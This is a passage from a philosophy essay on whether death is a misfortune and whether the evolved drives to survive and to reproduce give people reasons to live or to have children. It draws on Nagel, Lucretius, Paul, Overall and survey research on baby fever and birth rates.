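Nagel (1970), in *Death*, describes people who find death dreadful and people who have no objection to it, each group suspecting the other of being blind or confused. He sides with those who think it is bad. According to Oxford University Press's summary, he agrees that death is not a positive evil, but thinks it is a misfortune because it deprives a person of the good of life. He rejects step 1 because some misfortunes are never experienced. If a man's friends despise him behind his back and he never finds out, something bad has still happened to him. If the sailor had drowned, she would have lost years with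 her daughter, even though she would not have been there to miss them.

This seems right, and it explains her efforts better than Epicurus can. If he says she should hold on because more pleasant years lie ahead, it is hard to see how he can also say that losing those years would be no loss.

Epicurus's Roman follower Lucretius replied that nobody minds the ages that passed before she was born, and the time after death is just more of the same. One answer, which Kaufman explains in *Is Death Bad?*, is that a person could die later than she does but couldn't have been born much earlier, because a different egg and sperm would have produced someone else. Frozen embryos are an awkward exception. Doctors can freeze an embryo for fifteen years, and if they had implanted it sooner, the same human organism would have started life earlier. Kaufman replies that people care about their actual lives,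 with their particular memories and attachments, and those could not simply have started sooner. For example, he couldn't have met his wife before she was born.

An evolutionary explanation of the fear of death supports each side less than it may seem to. An ancestor who worried about danger ahead could avoid it, while one who regretted the centuries before his birth gained nothing. That would explain why people mind death but not the time before they were born, but Lucretius could accept the explanation and still call the difference a bias. Epicurus could add a debunking argument, that selection would have made people afraid of death whether or not it was bad for them. He would be right about the fear, but Nagel's argument starts from what the sailor would have lost by dying, which she can list calmly once she is ashore.

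The explanation also fits some fears of death better than others. When a wave breaks over the hull, fear makes the sailor tighten her grip, which is the sort of response that kept her ancestors alive. The dread that some people feel at night when they think about no longer existing is different, because they can do nothing about it. Cochrane suggests that people facing a threat usually estimate whether they can cope with it and are calmed if they can, but someone who imagines her own absence finds no means of coping, so she panics. If he is right, this dread may be a side effect of two useful abilities, fearing threats and thinking ahead. He also thinks it is in one way a good sign, because a person feels it only if she wants to live.

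### When someone cannot feel the drive

People with severe depression can temporarily lose the feeling that anything is worth doing, including staying alive. They still have reasons to live during that time. If instinct were the only reason to live, they would have none until the feeling came back. Their case therefore counts heavily against the idea that the reason to live lies in the drive to survive.

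Value-based theories explain this easily. Her friendships, the music she likes and the years ahead of her are worth having, whether or not she can feel it today.

Theories that start from what a person wants can reach the same conclusion. Williams discounts desires that rest on false beliefs, and depression often produces such beliefs. It can convince people that they will never feel better, or that others would be better off without them. These beliefs feel like insight but are usually symptoms. Frankfurt allows that something may be important to a person if she would care about it once she was properly acquainted with it. So these theories can appeal to what a depressed person would want if she were well.

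One reason to give her wishes when well more weight than her wishes now is that illness limits the evidence she can draw on. Depressed people often find it hard to remember good times in any detail or to imagine enjoying anything, which makes it harder to weigh up the future. Frankfurt also points out that people who want their misery to stop may still love life. He says they would end the misery and keep living if they could.

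The will to live also changes over time. Cochrane cites research in which even terminally ill patients rated theirs quite differently at different times, and relieving their pain made a difference. Depression is treatable, and most people who come through it are glad they did. Anyone who feels they don't want to live can talk to a doctor or call a crisis line today.

A desire-based theory depends on the claim that she would want to live if she were well. That is true of almost everyone, but a value-based theory has the advantage of not needing it. She doesn't have to decide which theory is right before acting on her reason to live. The woman whose damaged brain never makes her thirsty can drink by the clock. Similarly, someone who can't feel the wish to live can rely on what she knew before she was ill, and on what the people who love her tell her, until she can feel it again.

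## Is the drive to reproduce a reason to have children?

Staying alive helps with almost any goal, but having children doesn't. Two sisters in their thirties visit a friend who has just had a baby. Afterwards, the elder says she wants a child so much that it hurts. The younger says the baby was lovely but she has never wanted one. Someone who appeals to the drive to reproduce might say that both sisters have a reason to have children, and that the younger can't feel hers, much as a depressed person may be unable to feel her reasons to live.

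### Sex, attachment and the wish for a child

People use "the drive to reproduce" for several different motives. Sexual desire often leads to children, but it isn't a desire for them. Parental attachment makes people look after a child they already have, and a man who never wanted children may adore his daughter. The elder sister, by contrast, wants a child who doesn't exist yet.

Sexual desire and attachment might have been enough to keep our ancestors reproducing, since people who wanted sex had babies and people who loved their babies raised them. In a 2025 essay quoted by Mein Naturwissenschaftsblog, the writer Josh Zlatkus argues that instincts help people choose a mate and protect a child, but that "our evolved psychology is, amazingly enough, fairly silent" on whether to have one, because people never had to decide before.

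As Bryan Caplan points out on Econlib, people could have sex without having babies as soon as they had worked out where babies come from. According to UnHerd (2024), the British birth rate fell from 4.6 children per woman to just over two between 1850 and 1920, long before the Pill. Caplan also thinks evolutionary theory should lead us to expect the demand for children to be as resilient as the demand for food. But people could have had several children without wanting any, whereas without hunger they would probably have starved.

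The biologist Lonnie Aarssen calls the wish for a child a "parenting drive", but he doesn't think it is ancient. Aarssen and Altman (2012), in *Fertility Preference Inversely Related to 'Legacy Drive' in Women*, argue that for most of history men largely controlled women's fertility. Women had children whether or not they wanted them, so selection had little opportunity to favour women who wanted them. On this account, people instead inherited a love of leisure and a wish to leave something of themselves behind. Once women could choose, careers and ideas began to compete with children.

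Aarssen and Altman surveyed 1,115 people at a Canadian university. Women and men both wanted 2.2 children on average. Women who cared more about fame or making discoveries tended to want fewer children, but men showed no such pattern. The connection was weak. For discoveries, the correlation was −0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation. Women may expect to do more of the childcare, which would explain the pattern without an inherited "legacy drive". The survey did not measure genetic influence.

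They predict that selection will now strengthen the parenting drive, because people who don't want children will leave few descendants. If they are right, the wish for a child is a poor example of a drive that evolution gave to everyone. The prediction also covers only what later generations will want, so it gives the younger sister no reason to want a child now.

Twin studies test more directly whether genes influence family size. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. In the simplest method, heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If numbers of children correlate at 0.35 in identical pairs and 0.20 in fraternal pairs, heritability is 2 × (0.35 − 0.20), or 30 per cent. In Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959, Joseph Rodgers and colleagues (2001) found a moderate genetic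 influence on the number of children and a stronger one on the age at which people first tried to have a child. Published estimates for family size range from near zero to about 50 per cent, depending on sex, country and generation. Using DNA data, Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015) attributed about 10 per cent of the differences in family size among British and Dutch women to common genetic variants.

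As with finger number, these figures can't show whether everyone has a drive to reproduce. Genes could also affect family size through health or time spent in education, without affecting how much anyone wants a child.

### Who feels the wish?

Many people feel a strong longing for a baby. Brase and Brase (2012), in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, asked 337 students and 853 internet users how often they felt "baby fever". Men and women gave different answers, and not just because they differed in how much they wanted sex. Live Science reports that the sexes converged in their thirties, and that men in their forties felt baby fever more often than women of the same age. Many people had strong positive and strong negative feelings about babies at the same time.

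But the wish isn't universal. In a survey of 1,560 Finns described in Bet On It's *Baby Fever*, 14 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men in their thirties had never felt a strong wish for a child. Rotkirch, Basten and colleagues (2012), in *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation*, found that about a third of Finnish men first felt the longing when they were already trying for a child, so it can't have been the reason they started trying.

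The wish also depends heavily on circumstances. Rotkirch (2026), in *Think about it all the time*, reports that far fewer Finns said they had ever felt baby fever in 2023 than in 2007. Genes can't have changed that much in sixteen years. About one person in seven first felt it when falling in love or in a steady relationship, and a similar share when a friend or relative had a baby. Rotkirch thinks people evolved to respond to signs of whether it is a good time to have a child, including money, a partner and help from relatives. If so, following one's evolved psychology could mean having a baby, waiting or not having one, depending on the circumstances.

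### Hollingworth and Overall

In *Social Devices for Impelling Women to Bear and Rear Children*, the American psychologist Leta Hollingworth (1916) made an early case that maternal instinct is not enough to keep up the population. She quoted McDougall's claim that this instinct can override any other, even fear. She replied that there could be no better proof of its insufficiency than the "drastic laws" against birth control, abortion, infanticide and the desertion of infants, since nobody would need them if instinct were enough. She compared childbearing to soldiering, because both are dangerous but necessary to a nation, so those in power press people into them. She expected that maternal interest, if it could be measured, would vary as other traits do, from women with none, through a majority with a moderate amount, to women who want to do nothing else.

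This is a good argument against an overpowering instinct in every woman, but it doesn't show that there is no instinct. A law against birth control may restrain a woman who wants three children rather than nine. Hollingworth recognised this, and wrote that nobody would know how much instinct could do alone until the social pressure to have children stopped. That pressure has since eased in many countries and birth rates have fallen, but the cost of raising children and women's other opportunities have changed too, so the fall isn't clear evidence of how strong the instinct is.

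The Canadian philosopher Christine Overall, in *Why Choosing to Have Children Is an Ethical Issue*, uses Hollingworth's observation in a broader argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People have many natural urges that they should resist or treat with caution.
2. So the naturalness of an urge doesn't by itself justify acting on it.
3. Growing numbers of women don't feel a drive to have children, or don't feel it strongly enough to act on it.
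4. So even if there is a parenting drive, it isn't an adequate reason to have a child.

She is answering the philosopher James Lenman, who called it "foolish" to ask why people want children, since they are partly just programmed to. Steps 1 and 2 are enough to answer him. The programming would explain why the elder sister wants a child, but she could still ask whether to have one. Step 3 also shows that an appeal to the drive leaves out many of the people it is supposed to cover.

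Overall also argues that because people always interpret their inner promptings, it makes no sense to credit instinct with behaviour such as having children. She gives the example of a fluttering in the stomach, which might be fear or a need for a snack. Her conclusion goes too far, because people also interpret thirst, and sometimes mistake it for hunger, but thirst is still inherited.

Rosalind Hursthouse thinks that, outside special contexts, asking what someone wants children for is as odd as asking what she wants health for. Christine Overall reads this as making having children the default, so that only people without them have to explain themselves. But Hursthouse's comparison supports only the more modest claim that children can be worth wanting for their own sake. Health is also worth wanting for its own sake, and people still sensibly give up some of it for other things.

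### A good reason that nobody inherited

Suppose the elder sister's wish for children began during summers in her grandmother's crowded kitchen, where she saw what a family could be like. Her wish is then neither inherited nor universal. But as with the urge to hit back on the railway platform, its origin doesn't settle whether it gives her a reason to have children. On a value-based theory, it does if what she wants is worth having.

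In an essay for Philosophy Press, the philosopher Jean Kazez makes a good case that parenthood can make a life more meaningful. On her account, a person has meaning in her life if she has goals that organise her time, is wholeheartedly committed to them, and still endorses them on reflection. She says that nobody sitting up with a sick child wonders what the point is. She accepts research suggesting that parents are on average no happier than other people, but compares them to mountain climbers, who are glad to climb although much of the climb is tedious. She also holds that music, study or a partner can give a life meaning in the same way, so her argument supports the elder sister without criticising the younger.

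Kazez agrees with Frankfurt that parents value their children so highly because they love them. That love can't yet give the elder sister a reason to have a child, because she has no child to love. But she can look forward to loving one, as people look forward to making friends in a new town before they have met anyone.

The sociologist Deborah Lupton, reviewing Overall's book, complains that it leaves out the body and its longings, and can't account for couples who go through repeated fertility treatment. Her objection doesn't make the appeal to naturalness succeed, but it is a fair point about how much the wish to have children can matter. Losing the chance to have them can be a serious loss, whatever the source of the wish. *Threat of biographical disruption* describes a survey of people facing infertility after cancer, in which 60.8 per cent of the women and 53.1 per cent of the men agreed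 that they were "born to be a parent".

### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way:

1. To choose rationally by what each outcome would be like, a person has to know at least roughly how good each would be for her.
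2. Nobody can know what it is like to have her own child until she has one.
3. So, before she has one, nobody can know even roughly how good it would be for her.
4. So nobody can rationally choose on this basis, either to have a child or to remain childless.

For step 2, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, knows all the physics of colour but not what it is like to see red. Paul thinks that a person without children is in Mary's position and that babysitting a niece doesn't help much. By contrast, Overall thinks people can learn a good deal by watching friends who have had children or chosen not to.

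Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home reported, on average, lower satisfaction with life than other people. If a woman who had always longed for a child ignored her own feelings and decided by these averages, she would have to stay childless because of other people's answers, which Paul finds bizarre.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, disputes step 3. They argue that similar experiences give people partial knowledge, which is often enough to estimate how desirable a new one would be. Nathaniel Sharadin (2015) likewise argues that reasonable expectations are enough. This seems right for many choices. Suppose the elder sister thinks that motherhood would either suit her or not, and that she would gain about as much if it did as she would lose if it didn't. Then she only needs to know which is more likely. Paul could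 reply that she has no grounds for thinking the gain and the loss are about equal, and that reply has some force for an experience this intense.

If Paul is even partly right, the wish for a child is a less reliable sign than most wishes that you'll like what you get. Someone who wants a second helping knows what the first was like, but the elder sister doesn't know what having a child is like, and having one may change what she wants. So if she wants one because she pictures happy afternoons in the park, she should trust the wish less than usual. But Paul's argument doesn't apply to a choice made on other grounds. If she wants to bring someone up, whatever that turns out to be like, her wish may carry more weight than usual, because she has no reliable forecast to set against it.

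The same goes for the younger sister. If she is avoiding motherhood only because she is sure she would be miserable, she is more confident than she should be. But if she wants to give her time to her work and friends, she doesn't need to predict how she would feel as a mother.

Paul concludes, more harshly, that people who can't conceive aren't rational to feel deep sadness if they wanted a child because of what they thought it would be like, although she doesn't think their sadness is wrong or blameworthy. Most of them probably have other reasons to grieve too. A couple may grieve because they will never bring up a child together, and they don't need to know how that would have felt for their grief to be rational.

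### Another person's life

Paul sets morality aside, but another person's life depends on the choice to have a child. Christine Overall stresses that a child is vulnerable and can't consent to being born. She concludes that choosing to have children needs more careful justification than choosing not to.

A strong wish for a child does little to meet this demand. Overall cites the philosopher Mianna Lotz, who found little evidence connecting people's motives for having children with how well they bring them up. Domestic violence, alcohol misuse and poverty are better predictors of bad parenting. A man who longs for a child may still hit his partner, and a couple may bring up an unplanned child very well.

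Andes (2021), in *The Ethics of Procreation and Parenthood in Affluent Nations*, rejects arguments that having children is always wrong or at least morally problematic. He proposes that financially secure people in rich countries may have a child if they reasonably expect its life to contain more benefit than harm and bring it up to cope with life's tragedies. At most, they also owe it to other people to prepare the child to leave the world better than it would otherwise have been. A strong longing for a child is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting these conditions.

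A wish also doesn't give anyone a claim on another person's body. If the elder sister's partner were a woman who didn't want to be pregnant, the elder sister's longing would be a reason to discuss adoption or carrying the child herself, but it wouldn't oblige her partner to carry one.

Overall's demand for justification seems fair on moral grounds, because a badly treated child has someone to blame, whereas the younger sister isn't letting down a child by not having one. But many prospective parents can meet the demand fairly easily, and it doesn't make the elder sister's personal reasons any weaker than the younger sister's.

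### Is it irrational not to want children?

In 1915 a New York newspaper reported a neurologist, Max Schlapp, as saying that any woman who doesn't want children is "abnormal". Hollingworth quoted him as an example of social pressure. If "abnormal" means unusual, the claim is about how many women want children, and being unusual isn't a mistake. Calling people irrational for not wanting children is a stronger charge, and anyone who makes it has to say which standard those people fail.

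Having children isn't one of the younger sister's ends, so she isn't being inconsistent when she takes no steps towards it. She would be substantively irrational only if everyone had a strong enough reason to have children and she failed to respond to it. Parenthood may well be valuable, but so are medicine and music, and nobody thinks a person is irrational for not wanting to be a doctor. People can't do everything worth doing. Even Foot, who judged human beings by what their form of life requires, held that choosing not to have children need not be a bad choice, because other goods, such as the demands of work, can give a person reason to renounce family life.

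People usually aren't trying to leave descendants, as Tooby and Cosmides argued, so rejecting parenthood isn't the paradox for biologists that Aarssen and Altman describe, even though someone without children has no direct descendants. The elder sister can know exactly why babies affect her and still think that bringing one up would be a good way to spend twenty years, so people who look down on baby fever are wrong when they suggest that she has been misled by her genes.

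### What falling birth rates show

Birth rates below two children per woman don't necessarily show that something has gone wrong with people's reasons, as some people think. Hanson treats these rates as a sign that modern culture has become less adaptive, but what is less adaptive need not be less rational. UnHerd offers an evolutionary explanation that doesn't involve bad reasoning, in which parents weigh the number of children they have against how much they can invest in each. Rotkirch goes further and says that any scientific analysis should begin by assuming that young adults respond rationally to their surroundings. This is an assumption, not a finding, but she has some evidence for it. For Finnish women born to well-off families between 1960 and 1980, the best age to have a first child in terms of income was about 32. These women had their first child at about 29 on average, and the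 average for highly educated women has since risen above 31.

People can still fail to get what they want. The female students in Aarssen and Altman's survey wanted 2.24 children on average, when Canadian women were having about 1.6. Some of the students may have given the answer they thought was expected. But Rotkirch also describes people who remain childless against their wishes because they overestimated their chances of conceiving after 35. Their mistake is a false belief about how to get what they want, which accurate information could correct. For example, the usual advice for couples who want two children and hope to conceive naturally is to start before the woman turns 30.

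In other cases the obstacle is circumstance. Commonweal's review of a book by Anastasia Berg and Rachel Wiseman reports that the hesitant people they interviewed most often mentioned money, careers or the lack of a suitable partner. Gauthier, Mynarska and Alkoç (2026), in *The ambivalent childbearing motivations among young adults*, find that many people see benefits in having children, but that their concerns often outweigh them. A government that made housing or childcare cheaper might change some of these decisions without changing what anyone values.

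A shrinking population can cause hardship, for instance when fewer workers have to support more pensioners. That is a reason for citizens to reform pensions or make parenthood easier. But one more child would make almost no difference, so the hardship gives the younger sister hardly any reason to have one.
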